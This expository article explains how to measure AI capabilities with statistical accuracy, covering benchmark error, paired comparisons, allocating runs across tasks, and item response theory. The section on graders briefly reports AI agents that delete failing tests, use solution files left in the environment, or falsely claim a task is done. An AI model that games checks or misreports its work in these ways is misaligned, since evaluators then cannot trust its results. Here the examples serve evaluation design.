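# The cost and difficulty of measuring AI capabilities accurately

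## What it means to measure an AI system's capability accurately

An AI system's capability is what the system can do under stated conditions, such as answering chemistry exam questions or fixing a bug in a program with a set amount of computation. Developers measure capabilities to decide whether a model is ready for release, companies to choose between products, and governments to judge whether a model could help someone attack a computer network or build a weapon. Evaluators can't measure a capability directly, so they infer it from how the model performs on tasks. They usually use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the result is usually a score, the share of tasks the model passes.

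Every score has some error, and reducing it takes money, time or expert labour. Research on how large the error is, and how much of it money can remove, is still new. Keller, Steed and Bergman observe in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that many evaluations do not state precisely what they measured. They add that some reports leave out error bars and many offer no comparison with human performance.

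### One evaluation from start to finish

An evaluator who wants to know how well a language model repairs faults in software has to decide which programs and faults to use and what counts as a repair. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), whose members are nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) as guidance for outside testers. The guidance calls what an evaluator wants to measure a "measurement construct", an abstract concept that is "not directly measurable".

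The evaluator then collects tasks, say 200 of them. Each consists of a program with a known fault, a written report of the fault, and a set of automated checks that a repaired program should pass. The choice of tasks already introduces error. Two hundred faults are a tiny fraction of those in the world's software, and by chance they may be easier or harder than most. They may all come from programs written in one language. Some may also have appeared in the model's training data, in which case it will score higher than it would on new tasks.

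The way evaluators access a model can also affect the results. Most send their requests over the internet to a company that runs the model on its own servers, and NAAIMES warns that different providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. For instance, one provider may accept shorter inputs or store the model's internal numbers less precisely to save memory. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks on many models, found that bugs and instability at providers were the biggest source of evaluation errors, especially for newer models.

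Between the model and the tasks sits the harness, the software that gives the model its instructions, tools and memory. A clumsy harness leaves abilities unused and pushes the score down, so evaluators try out several versions, a practice they call capability elicitation. This creates an opposite danger. An evaluator who adjusts the harness on the same tasks that produce the final score will fit it to the quirks of those tasks, and the score will come out too high. NAAIMES counts this among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point it recommends a handful of tasks for exploration, 70–80% of the set for tuning, and 20–30% for the final score. The remedy has a price: of the 200 tasks, only 40 to 60 would remain for the result that the evaluator reports, and fewer tasks mean more luck in the score. (NAAIMES treats the percentages as a rule of thumb; with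 a very large set of tasks the tuning share can be much smaller.)

Even the computer on which a model does its tasks can affect the result. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, examined this on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. If the memory limit leaves no headroom, a brief spike in memory use can kill a run that would otherwise have succeeded.

A run is one attempt at one task. Language models generate text partly at random, so two runs on the same task can produce different results. Evaluators can turn off this sampling randomness, but some variation remains because providers process requests in batches, and the make-up of a batch can alter the output. If an evaluator uses only one run per task, the results reflect chance as well as ability.

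A grader then decides whether each run passed. Anthropic calls the complete record of a run the transcript and the final state of the environment the outcome. An agent (a model that works over many steps with tools) may end a transcript by saying it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation, and a grader that looks only at that statement passes a failed run. Models can also pass the automated checks in the software example without solving the task. NAAIMES lists models that removed the failing checks or found a solution file left in the test environment. Checks can also reject a correct repair that their writer did not foresee. Where no program can verify an answer, as with an essay or a research plan, evaluators often use a second AI model as the grader and then need to compare its verdicts with human judgement on a sample.

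The evaluator also has to choose how to combine repeated runs into a score. Suppose the evaluator makes three independent runs on every task, and the model has an even chance of passing any task on any run. The average over all runs will be about 50%. If the evaluator instead counts a task as passed when at least one of the three runs passes, the expected score is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. Both scores are correct, but the first measures how the model does on a typical attempt, while the second measures what it can do with three tries and someone to pick out the success. Readers need to know which rule was used to interpret either score.

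### Accuracy, precision and the two kinds of error

The terms for sorting these errors come from metrology, the science of measurement. The *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (JCGM, 2012) defines accuracy as how closely a measured value agrees with a true value of the quantity someone intends to measure. Precision is how closely repeated measurements agree with one another, whether or not they are right.

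Measurement error has two components. Random error, such as luck between runs, varies unpredictably from one measurement to the next and shrinks when the evaluator averages over more measurements. Systematic error, or bias, stays constant or changes predictably, and averaging does not reduce it. A wrong answer key produces systematic error, as does a harness that lacks a tool the model needs. The ISO standard *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023) accordingly treats accuracy as a combination of precision and "trueness", the closeness of the long-run average to the true value.

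An invented example shows how the two can come apart. Let the true pass rate of a model on some kind of task be 70%, and let two laboratories each measure it five times. Laboratory A obtains 61, 60, 62, 61 and 61%. Laboratory B obtains 66, 75, 70, 64 and 75%. A's results are far more precise, but they average 61%, and the typical error of a single measurement (the square root of the mean squared error) is about 9 points. B's results scatter widely around an average of 70%, with a typical error of about 4.5 points. In general

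mean squared error = bias² + variance,

and A has almost no variance and a bias of −9. The trouble is that nobody at laboratory A can discover this by repeating the measurement. JCGM notes that a correction can compensate for a known systematic error, but the laboratory would have to learn about it from somewhere else.

Metrologists distinguish repeatability, the precision one team gets with the same procedure and equipment over a short time, from reproducibility, the precision across different teams, places and measuring systems. ISO treats these as the two extremes, with the least variation under repeatability conditions and the most under reproducibility conditions. If a laboratory's harness or provider shifts its results by a constant amount, that offset shows up as variation once several laboratories compare results. Error bars based only on repeated runs of the same code describe repeatability,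 so they will usually be too narrow for a reader who wants to know what a second laboratory would find.

Machine learning uses "accuracy" and "precision" differently from metrology. The City of San José's table of common AI metrics gives the standard machine learning definitions: "accuracy" is the percentage of predictions that are correct, and "precision" is how often a model is correct when it predicts a certain class. Below, *score* means the share of correct answers, and accuracy and precision keep their metrological meanings. A score of 95% can therefore be a much less accurate measurement than a score of 20%.

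### Reliability and validity

Educational testing is in some ways a nearer relative than physics, since examiners also infer an ability from answers to a limited number of questions. NCME's *Testing Standards* page describes the field's main code of practice, which three American professional associations have published together since 1966. Much of the field's reasoning starts from classical test theory, whose basic equation is

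X = T + E,

where X is the observed score, T the "true score" and E the error. The true score is the average that a test-taker would get over infinitely many hypothetical repetitions of the testing procedure, with no memory of earlier rounds. It follows that E averages to zero. If E is also unrelated to T, the variances add, and reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from real differences between test-takers:

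reliability = Var(T) / Var(X) = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E)).

A benchmark's reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from differences in the models' true scores. Testers estimate it, for example, from the correlation between scores on two equivalent forms of a test. Reliability depends on which models take the test. If a benchmark's random error has a standard deviation of 2 points, its reliability is 100/104, or 0.96, across a mixed group of models whose true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. Across a group of leading models whose true scores have a standard deviation of only 2 points, the same benchmark's reliability falls to 4/8, or 0.5, and half of the observed variance is noise. So a test that separates weak models from strong ones very well may still be a poor guide to which of the strongest is best.

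The name "true score" is also somewhat misleading. If the answer key is wrong on 10 of 200 questions, a flawless model will score 95% every time it takes the test, so its true score in the theory's sense is 95%. The error term E contains only random error, so the effect of the faulty key is included in T, and no reliability coefficient will detect it.

Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretation of a score for a particular use. It applies to the claim drawn from a score, not to the test alone. A score on the 200 repair tasks may be good evidence that a model can fix small faults that someone has already described, but weak evidence that it could take over maintaining a large program. Keller and colleagues give the example of claims about "mathematical reasoning" that rest on a benchmark of correct answers to mathematics problems. The error from such gaps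 between claim and test can be much larger than the random error.

### Which true value?

Accuracy is closeness to a true value, and the examples so far have assumed that there is one. In metrology, JCGM describes the true value as unknowable in practice. It also sets out an approach in which there is no single true value, because every definition of a quantity leaves out some detail and is therefore consistent with a set of values. A steel rod, for example, has one length at 20 °C and another at 23 °C, so "the length of the rod" is definite only when somebody states the temperature. Similarly, a model's ability to repair software depends on the tools, the computation and the number of attempts that the evaluator allows, which is why the definition of capability includes the words "under stated conditions".

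Stating the conditions still leaves open which tasks the claim is about. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which NIST published in February 2026 as AI 800-3, separate two quantities that a single reported percentage can stand for. "Benchmark accuracy" is performance on the fixed set of questions in the benchmark. "Generalized accuracy" is performance on all potential questions similar to those in it. (Both names use "accuracy" in the machine-learning sense.) In symbols, let pᵢ be the probability that the model passes task i on a single run. For a benchmark of n tasks,

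benchmark accuracy = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n,

while generalized accuracy is the expected value of p for a task that comes at random from the wider population.

The same score can estimate both benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, but the uncertainty differs. A perfectly consistent model might pass 140 of the 200 repair tasks every time and fail the other 60 every time. One run per task would then measure its benchmark accuracy as exactly 70%. Its generalized accuracy would remain uncertain, because another 200 tasks from the same population might have yielded 66% or 74%. Even a thousand more runs on the original tasks would not reduce that uncertainty. Real models are inconsistent, so an estimate of their generalized accuracy has random error from both the runs and the selection of tasks, and only new tasks reduce the error from task selection.

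According to NIST's *New Report*, the announcement of the publication, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The higher-ranked model is then better on the benchmark's questions, but the evidence does not establish that it is better at questions of that kind. A developer checking whether a new version does worse than the old one on a fixed internal test needs only benchmark accuracy, whereas a buyer who will use the model on other tasks needs generalized accuracy.

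Even the wider interval for generalized accuracy is optimistic, because it treats the benchmark as a random sample from a population of similar questions. Hardly anyone builds benchmarks that way. Authors pick tasks that they can find, that current models do not all pass, and that a program can grade. The interval accounts for random sampling error but not for the effect of these choices.

### The missing reference standard

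A laboratory can check its scales by weighing a certified mass. ISO calls the practical substitute for a true value an "accepted reference value" and lists four sources for it: scientific theory, experimental work by a national or international organisation, the consensus of a collaborative experiment, and, when none of these is available, the mean of a specified population of measurements.

There are few independent ways to check a measurement of AI capability. No theory predicts what share of software faults a given model should repair, and no institute keeps a reference model whose capability it has established by a better method than testing. Laboratories could all test one archived model and compare results to find differences in their harnesses and providers, but agreement would show only that they run the test in the same way.

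Epoch AI checked the scores that developers report for their own models on GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, by running the benchmark independently under standardised conditions. It treated its own results as a strong estimate of the actual values and found that most developers' figures aligned closely with them. This is good evidence against widespread exaggeration, but it doesn't show whether the questions themselves are sound, because both sides used the same benchmark. A wrong answer in the key or a bias in the choice of topics would move both scores together. Any outside standard would also be a test with its own errors, because capability does not exist apart from performance on tasks.

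### Three costs that recur

The errors above can be at least partly fixed, and most of the expense of doing so falls into three categories. One is making tasks, which means paying experts to write and check them, and paying again whenever a benchmark becomes too easy or leaks into training data. NAAIMES advises keeping questions or answers private to reduce the risk of leaks, but this also makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes.

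Human comparison data is a separate expense. A score of 10% may be strong or poor, and evaluators can often tell which only by having people attempt the same tasks. NAAIMES adds that these human baselines should be statistically robust, which requires more than a couple of people. When a task takes a specialist a day, each additional attempt requires another day of specialist time.

The remaining cost is running and grading the tests. Each run uses computation, and more of it when the model is allowed to reason at length. People also have to read transcripts and check the graders. Automation lowers these costs considerably. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes automated benchmarks as a common measurement tool, particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources. But automation can make the tests less valid because, as NAAIMES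 warns, choosing to automate favours whatever a machine can easily score.

Spending money to reduce one source of error does not necessarily reduce the others. Running each task more times reduces the effect of chance in individual attempts, but not in the selection of tasks. Adding more tasks scored by the same faulty grader repeats the grader's bias. NAAIMES advises evaluators to balance the number of tasks and runs against their budget, but leaves open what evaluators with limited resources should prioritize.

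## How many tasks and repeated runs a given precision takes

An evaluator can calculate the best way to divide a budget between tasks and repeated runs if they know what a task costs, what a run costs, and how much results vary between tasks and between runs. The statistics behind this calculation are decades old. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) collected them for language model evaluations when developers usually bolded the best score without testing whether its lead could be due to chance.

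### The standard error of a score

Miller treats a benchmark's tasks as a random draw from a much larger population of tasks. Let p be the chance that the model passes a randomly chosen task on a single run. Each result is then 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p, which gives it a mean of p and a variance of

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

For n independent tasks the variances add up to np(1 − p). The score is the sum of the results divided by n, and dividing a quantity by n divides its variance by n², so the score has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The standard error, which is the typical size of the random error, is the square root of that:

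standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n).

If a model passes 80% of 500 tasks, the standard error of its score is √(0.16/500), or 1.8 points. On a large benchmark the error follows a roughly normal (bell-shaped) distribution, in which 95% of values lie within 1.96 standard errors of the centre, so the 95% confidence interval is 80% ± 3.5 points. The interval shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many. An interval of ±1.75 points takes 2,000 tasks, and ±0.9 points takes 8,000. Each halving therefore costs the benchmark's makers three times what they have already spent on tasks.

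The normal approximation is unreliable when tasks are few. If a model passes 18 of 20 tasks, the formula gives 90% ± 13 points, an interval that extends to 103%. If it passes all 20, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, show both faults on a real 20-question benchmark of tool use. They also simulated many thousands of evaluations with known pass rates. With 100 tasks, the 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer tasks they contained it even less often.

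Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval instead. It contains every true pass rate that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, with the standard error calculated from that pass rate rather than from the data. For 18 passes out of 20 it runs from 70% to 97%, and for 20 out of 20 from 84% to 100%. A Bayesian interval that initially treats all pass rates as equally likely works about as well, and either takes only a line or two of code. But the Wilson interval for 18 out of 20 is still 27 points wide, and many benchmarks of advanced abilities are small. Bowyer and colleagues mention one with 75 machine-learning competitions and another with 15 competition mathematics problems.

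### Detecting a gap between two models

Most readers of a score want to know whether one model is better than another. Suppose two models both pass about 80% of tasks, and their true pass rates differ by 2 percentage points. The evaluator wants only a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance (the test's "power") of detecting a real 2-point gap.

To meet the first condition, the evaluator announces a difference only if the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For the observed gap to clear that threshold 80% of the time, the true gap has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above it. The true gap δ must therefore be at least 2.80 standard errors. If V is the variance, on one task, of the difference between the two models' results, then the standard error of the gap is √(V/n), and solving for n gives

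n = 2.80² × V / δ² ≈ 7.85 × V / δ².

If each model answers its own set of tasks, the variances add, so V = 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32. Detecting a 2-point gap then takes about 6,300 tasks per model.

If both models attempt the same tasks, the evaluator can subtract their results task by task. The difference is 1 where only the first model passes, −1 where only the second does, and 0 where they agree. Let q₁ and q₂ be the shares of tasks that only the first and only the second model passes. Then

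V = q₁ + q₂ − (q₁ − q₂)².

Suppose the first model alone passes 6% of tasks and the second alone passes 4%, so they disagree on 10%. V is then just under 0.10, and detecting the same gap takes about 1,950 tasks. Fewer tasks are needed because those that are easy or hard for both models add variance to each score but none to the difference. Miller calls this reduction in variance "free", since it needs no extra runs, only a record of which tasks each model passed.

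Ten per cent is a fairly low rate of disagreement. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) applied paired comparison to more than 100,000 pairs of models across many benchmarks and found, as a rule of thumb, that with one run per task V is usually close to p(1 − p), the variance of a single model's result. For two models near 80%, that means V ≈ 0.16, or disagreement on about 16% of tasks, and detecting a 2-point gap takes about 3,100 tasks. Pairing therefore typically halves the number of tasks needed, and saves more when the models are unusually alike. By the same rule, the smallest gap that single runs can reliably detect on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of 500 software repair tasks, is about 5 points.

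Even a very large benchmark may fail to separate neighbours on a leaderboard. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, re-analysed the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with 14,042 questions. Ranking nine models involves 36 pairwise comparisons. If all nine were equally good, tests with a 5% error rate would still find about two false differences on average, so Chandrahas used a stricter threshold. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours were then not statistically significant, including the 0.8-point gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Only total scores were public, so Chandrahas had to treat the models as if they had answered different questions. A paired test, which compares two models question by question, might have separated some of the three pairs if the developers had released the per-question results they already had.

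### Tasks that resemble one another

These calculations assume that tasks are independent, but many benchmarks contain groups of related tasks, such as several questions about one passage. A model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong, so the second question provides less new information than the first.

Miller measured the effect of clustering on real benchmarks with Anthropic's models. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The ordinary formula gives a standard error of 0.44 points, while the clustered formula, which accounts for correlation between questions on the same passage, gives 1.34. The clustered error is about three times as large, so the variance is about nine times as large, and the 9,622 questions give about as much precision as roughly 1,000 independent ones. The clustered error was 1.9 times the ordinary one on MGSM, which translates 250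 mathematics problems into several languages, but only 1.1 times on RACE-H, another reading test.

Survey statisticians have a formula for this, the design effect. If tasks come in groups of g and ρ is the correlation between results within a group, grouping multiplies the variance by

1 + (g − 1)ρ.

With ρ = 0 grouping does no harm. With ρ = 1 every group counts as a single task.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, checked such predictions on a benchmark that turns school mathematics problems into templates and fills each one with different details. A small open model's score on 100 problems from 100 templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 points over repeated draws. When the 100 problems came from 10 templates, with 10 variants each, it was 9.2 points. The correlation within a template was about 0.74, so by the formula those 100 problems are worth about 13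 independent ones. The ordinary error bars did not widen at all, and the supposed 95% intervals contained the true value 51% of the time. (The formula predicts an increase of 2.8 times where Qiu measured 3.5. Qiu drew the 100 templates without repeats from a limited pool, which made their scores vary less than the formula assumes.)

Variants are the cheapest tasks to make, since a program can generate ten versions of a problem for almost nothing, but the first version provides most of the precision gained from all ten.

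Grouping tasks by source reduces precision less in software benchmarks. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 code repositories, and for a typical system the repository accounts for only about 3% of the variance in results. Even so, choosing 40 tasks from two repositories rather than at random raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points, so the 40 tasks gave about as much precision as 26 randomly chosen ones. Clustered error bars cannot correct for this, because two repositories provide very little information about how much repositories differ. When Qiu estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole repositories, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 53% of the time. Using the correlation from earlier evaluations worked much better. Public results from ten earlier systems predicted the increase in spread for a typical new system to within about 3% when the tasks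 came from two or more repositories.

### Variation between tasks and between runs

The variance p(1 − p) combines two things. Tasks differ in difficulty, and a model may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. With pᵢ again as the model's chance of passing task i, the total variance splits exactly into

p(1 − p) = Var(pᵢ) + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

The first term is the between-task variance, written b from here on, and the second is the within-task or run-to-run variance, w. If the evaluator runs each of n tasks m times and averages everything,

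variance of the score = (b + w/m) / n.

More runs per task reduce only the second term, so reducing b/n requires more tasks. In Miller's example, the pᵢ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so b = 1/12 and w = 1/6. Compared with one run per task, two runs cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

Miller advises against trying to eliminate w by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. At temperature zero, a model answering true-or-false questions always gives the answer it would otherwise give more often, so every pᵢ becomes 0 or 1. In the example above, w falls to zero but b triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The total is still 1/4, and repeated runs can no longer reduce any of it.

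The error bar for benchmark accuracy (accuracy on this fixed set of questions) depends only on w/(mn), while the error bar for generalized accuracy (accuracy on all similar questions) also depends on b. In AI 800-3, Keller and colleagues tested ways of estimating both kinds of accuracy on 22 leading models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning problems) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in many languages). The usual formula, the standard deviation of the results divided by √n, gave needlessly wide intervals for benchmark accuracy because it includes variation from the choice of questions. It was valid for generalized accuracy, and averaging several runs per question narrowed the interval.

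A generalized linear mixed model narrowed it further. In its simplest form, this kind of model sets

log(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)) = ability − difficultyᵢ,

and treats the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve. The extra precision depends on that assumption being roughly right, although the fitted model offers some ways to check it.

The same method also shows whether an evaluator should add questions or repeated runs. NIST describes two parts of BIG-Bench Hard, on each of which a set of models averaged about 83%. One has questions about small tables of data, and the other tests whether models can tell if an argument is logically valid. Compared with results on the logic questions, results on the table questions varied less between runs of the same question but more from one question to another. Extra runs would therefore do more to make the logic score precise, and extra questions would do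 more for the table score.

Confusing the two kinds of claim can make a ranking look much more certain than it is. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, and the error bars on its leaderboard reflect only the variation between repeated runs of those tasks. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) re-analysed 22,198 of its runs, by 17 models in six harnesses. By the published error bars, 4 of the 16 pairs of models adjacent in the ranking were distinguishable. None were once Messing included the selection of tasks and the differences between harnesses. The published intervals are defensible if they describe only those 89 tasks with one harness, but few people use the leaderboard for that purpose.

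### Dividing a budget between tasks and runs

Let a new task cost t and a run cost r. With m runs per task, a budget of C pays for n = C/(t + mr) tasks. Putting this into the formula for the variance of the score gives

variance = (b + w/m)(t + mr) / C,

and multiplying out the brackets gives

C × variance = bt + wr + mbr + wt/m.

Only the last two terms depend on m. One grows with the number of runs and the other shrinks, and because their product is constant, their sum is smallest when they are equal. Setting mbr = wt/m gives the best number of runs per task:

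m = √(wt / (br)).

Repeated runs are worth more when tasks are expensive and the model's results vary a lot from run to run, and less when runs are expensive or tasks differ greatly in difficulty. The total budget does not appear in the formula, so an evaluator with more money should add tasks and keep the number of runs per task the same.

Suppose a task costs $500 to write and check, a run costs $5, b = 0.10 and w = 0.06. (b and w must add up to 0.16 for a model that scores 80%.) The formula gives m = √(0.06 × 500 / (0.10 × 5)) = √60, or about 8. The table shows what $100,000 buys under these assumptions.

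| Runs per task | Tasks | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 198 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 192 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 185 | 2.4 |
| 16 | 172 | 2.5 |

Eight runs on each of 185 tasks give a more precise estimate than single runs on 198. To reach the same precision with single runs, the evaluator would need about 275 tasks and $139,000. Anything from 4 to 16 runs per task comes within a tenth of a point of the best result, so rough guesses at the variances are enough to choose the number of runs. Even unlimited free runs on the 185 tasks would only reduce the standard error to 2.3 points.

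The best number of runs per task, m, depends on the prices. If each run takes an agent many hours and costs $100, m falls to about 1.7, so one or two runs per task are enough. If the tasks already exist and cost nothing to use, the evaluator should run every one of them once before repeating any. Messing found that on MMLU, spending the budget on asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of spending it on new questions first. In the better design, he varied the wording of the prompt after using all 200 questions in his pool. At larger budgets, this reduced the error to about half that of asking every question once and stopping.

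Comparing two models on the same tasks favours more runs per task, because task difficulty largely cancels out of the difference, while each model's run-to-run variation does not. Suppose the two models in the example have the same b and w, and their chances of passing correlate at 0.9 across tasks. The between-task variance of the difference is then 0.10 + 0.10 − 2 × 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.02, and the within-task variance is 0.06 + 0.06 = 0.12. One run of both models costs $10, and the best m rises to about 17. With $100,000, the standard error of the difference is about 1.3 points, compared with 2.7 for one run per task.

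Wang's measurements suggest that this is the usual situation, since run-to-run variance exceeded the variance between questions in most of the paired comparisons. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models scoring near 50% must differ by about 11 points for the gap to be significant if the evaluator uses neither pairing nor repeated runs. Using either one lowers this threshold to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4. The pattern does not always hold. On a code-reasoning benchmark, run-to-run variance dominated at a temperature of 0.8, but variance between questions dominated at 0.2.

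Tasks and runs are also not the only sources of random error. If an AI model grades the answers, a different grader might have given a different score, and so might a different wording of the prompt. Messing adds a term for each source. The part of the error that comes from the choice of grader, for example, shrinks with the number of graders but stays the same however many tasks there are. In two applications, one rating the safety of answers and one rating political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70% smaller than those that included these sources, so the true uncertainty was two to three times as large as the stated one. (Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, quotes Messing's figure as 40 to 60%.)

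Collecting more data with a single grader and prompt can make the error bars more misleading. On matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers, Messing's conventional 95% intervals worked reasonably well with 100 matches. With 2,000 matches, they contained the right value only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around the average of one grader with one prompt. For the safety ratings, using three graders and three prompts cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five prompts and eight repetitions reduced it by a further 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

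These figures depend on treating graders as a sample from a wider group. If an evaluator only wants to know what three particular graders would decide, Messing's intervals are wider than necessary and contain the right value 99 to 100% of the time. Graders are also not always the largest source of noise. Kaplan measured whether further training had changed a model's willingness to do harmful things, and found that most of the noise came from the model's own variability, so adding questions improved precision more than a better grader would have. A small pilot with a few tasks, runs, prompts and graders is a practical way to find the largest source of noise before committing the main budget.

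### Inconsistency as a property of the model

Averaging over repeated runs reduces the effect of w on a score, but w still matters to someone who will use the model only once on each task. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) contrasts an agent that always fails on the same identifiable tasks with one that fails on different tasks each time. Both may score 80%, but only the first agent's failures can be avoided by not giving it those tasks.

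Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced a score that separates the two cases. Their benchmark has an agent deal with simulated customers of a shop or an airline, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all of k independent runs on a task succeed, averaged over tasks:

pass^k = average of pᵢᵏ.

An agent that always passes the same 80% of tasks has a pass^8 of 80%, while one with an 80% chance on every task has a pass^8 of 0.8⁸, or 17%. Since pᵢ − pᵢ² = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), the drop from pass^1 to pass^2 is exactly the variance w. In the budget example, the model that passes 80% of single runs would pass both of two runs on 74% of tasks.

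GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, passed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single run, but its pass^8, the chance of passing a task on all eight runs, was about 25%. If it had either always passed or always failed each task, its pass^8 would also have been 61%. If it had had a 61% chance of passing every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. So GPT-4o was reliable on some tasks and erratic on many others, which the single-run pass rate doesn't show.

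Newer models score much higher, but their consistency has improved less. The Princeton comment drew on tests of 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs. In the later version of that study, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task of two benchmarks. They measured outcome consistency as

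average of (2p̂ᵢ − 1)²,

where p̂ᵢ is the share of the five runs that passed task i. The value is 1 for a task that always passes or always fails and falls towards 0 for one that passes half the time. Consistency was low to modest for all the models, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Overall reliability, which also covers robustness to changed conditions and how well a model predicts its own failures, rose only slightly over 24 months in which scores rose a great deal. ("Reliability" here has its engineering meaning and not the test-theory one.)

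With only five runs, the measure overstates the consistency of erratic agents. A task that an agent passes exactly half the time gets an average value of 0.2 instead of 0. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 tasks in τ-bench's airline section, one of their two benchmarks, because the others contained errors. That is too few to rank individual models with any confidence. They also used one harness per benchmark, and the same models might have been more consistent with a different one. The general finding of low consistency is better supported, since it appears in every model and on both benchmarks.

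Some users can also remove inconsistency by running a model several times. Wang notes that a model with a 60% chance of being right on every true-or-false question will get nearly all of them right if it answers each one many times and takes the majority answer. A programmer with good automated tests can discard failed attempts and keep one that works. An agent that issues refunds or deletes files gets only one attempt at each case, so pass^k over the number of cases it will handle is closer to what its owner needs to know than the average score.

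## Task difficulty, saturated benchmarks and common scales

The standard errors calculated so far describe the error in a score, but most readers want to use the score to judge ability. On a test that is too easy, a score with a small standard error can still be a very imprecise measure of ability. If every leading model passes 99% of a benchmark's tasks, the error bars on their scores are tiny, but the scores hardly separate the models. Educational testers handle this problem with item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' ability and task difficulty together.

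### How much one task adds

In the two-parameter version of the theory, the chance that a model passes a task is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is the task's discrimination, which sets how sharply the task separates weaker models from stronger ones. Ability and difficulty share one scale. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty passes half the time, and as ability rises the chance climbs along an S-shaped curve towards 100%. Rearranging the formula gives log(P/(1 − P)) = a(θ − b), so on a task with a = 1 each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of passing by e, or about 2.7. (The simple mixed model in NIST's AI 800-3 is the same formula with one value of a for every task.)

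The value of a task for estimating θ depends on how strongly its result responds to ability and how noisy that result is. A small change in ability changes the chance of passing at the rate aP(1 − P), which is largest when P is one half. The result of a single run has a variance of P(1 − P). Statisticians define the task's information as the square of the first quantity divided by the second:

information = [aP(1 − P)]² / [P(1 − P)] = a²P(1 − P).

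Information adds up over independent tasks, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. With a = 1, a task that the model passes half the time contributes 0.25. A task that it passes 95% of the time contributes 0.0475, about a fifth as much, and one that it passes 99% of the time contributes 0.0099, about a twenty-fifth as much. The formula is symmetric, so tasks that the model almost never passes contribute just as little.

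The table applies this to a benchmark of 500 equally difficult tasks with a = 1.

| Share of tasks passed | Standard error of the score (points) | Standard error of ability (units of θ) | Tasks needed to match 500 that the model passes half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.2 | 0.09 | 500 |
| 80% | 1.8 | 0.11 | 780 |
| 95% | 1.0 | 0.21 | 2,630 |
| 99% | 0.4 | 0.45 | 12,630 |

As the score rises, the error bar on the score narrows but the error bar on ability widens, because near the top of the scale a large difference in ability changes the score very little. Under this model, going from 95% to 99% takes as much extra ability as going from 50% to 84%.

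Real benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks. Suppose a model passes 450 tasks 99% of the time and another 50 tasks half the time, for an overall score of 94%. The 50 hard tasks supply about three quarters of the information about the model's ability. Deleting the 450 easy ones would raise the standard error of the ability estimate only from 0.24 to 0.28, which is why researchers can shorten some benchmarks drastically with little loss of precision. Adding a thousand more easy tasks would help about as much as adding 40 hard ones.

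Discrimination is squared in the formula, so a task with a = 2 gives four times as much information as one with a = 1 about a model whose ability equals the task's difficulty. But the information also falls faster as models improve, and for a model two units above that difficulty, the a = 2 task gives only two thirds as much information as the a = 1 task. A benchmark of highly discriminating tasks of similar difficulty will therefore separate models well for a while and then stop doing so rather suddenly.

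### Saturation in 60 benchmarks

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. Even benchmarks designed to be extremely hard have become saturated. The writer Benjamin Todd reported in October 2026 that models had reached 94% by September on FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems. A task that a model passes 94% of the time gives 23% as much information as one it passes half the time.

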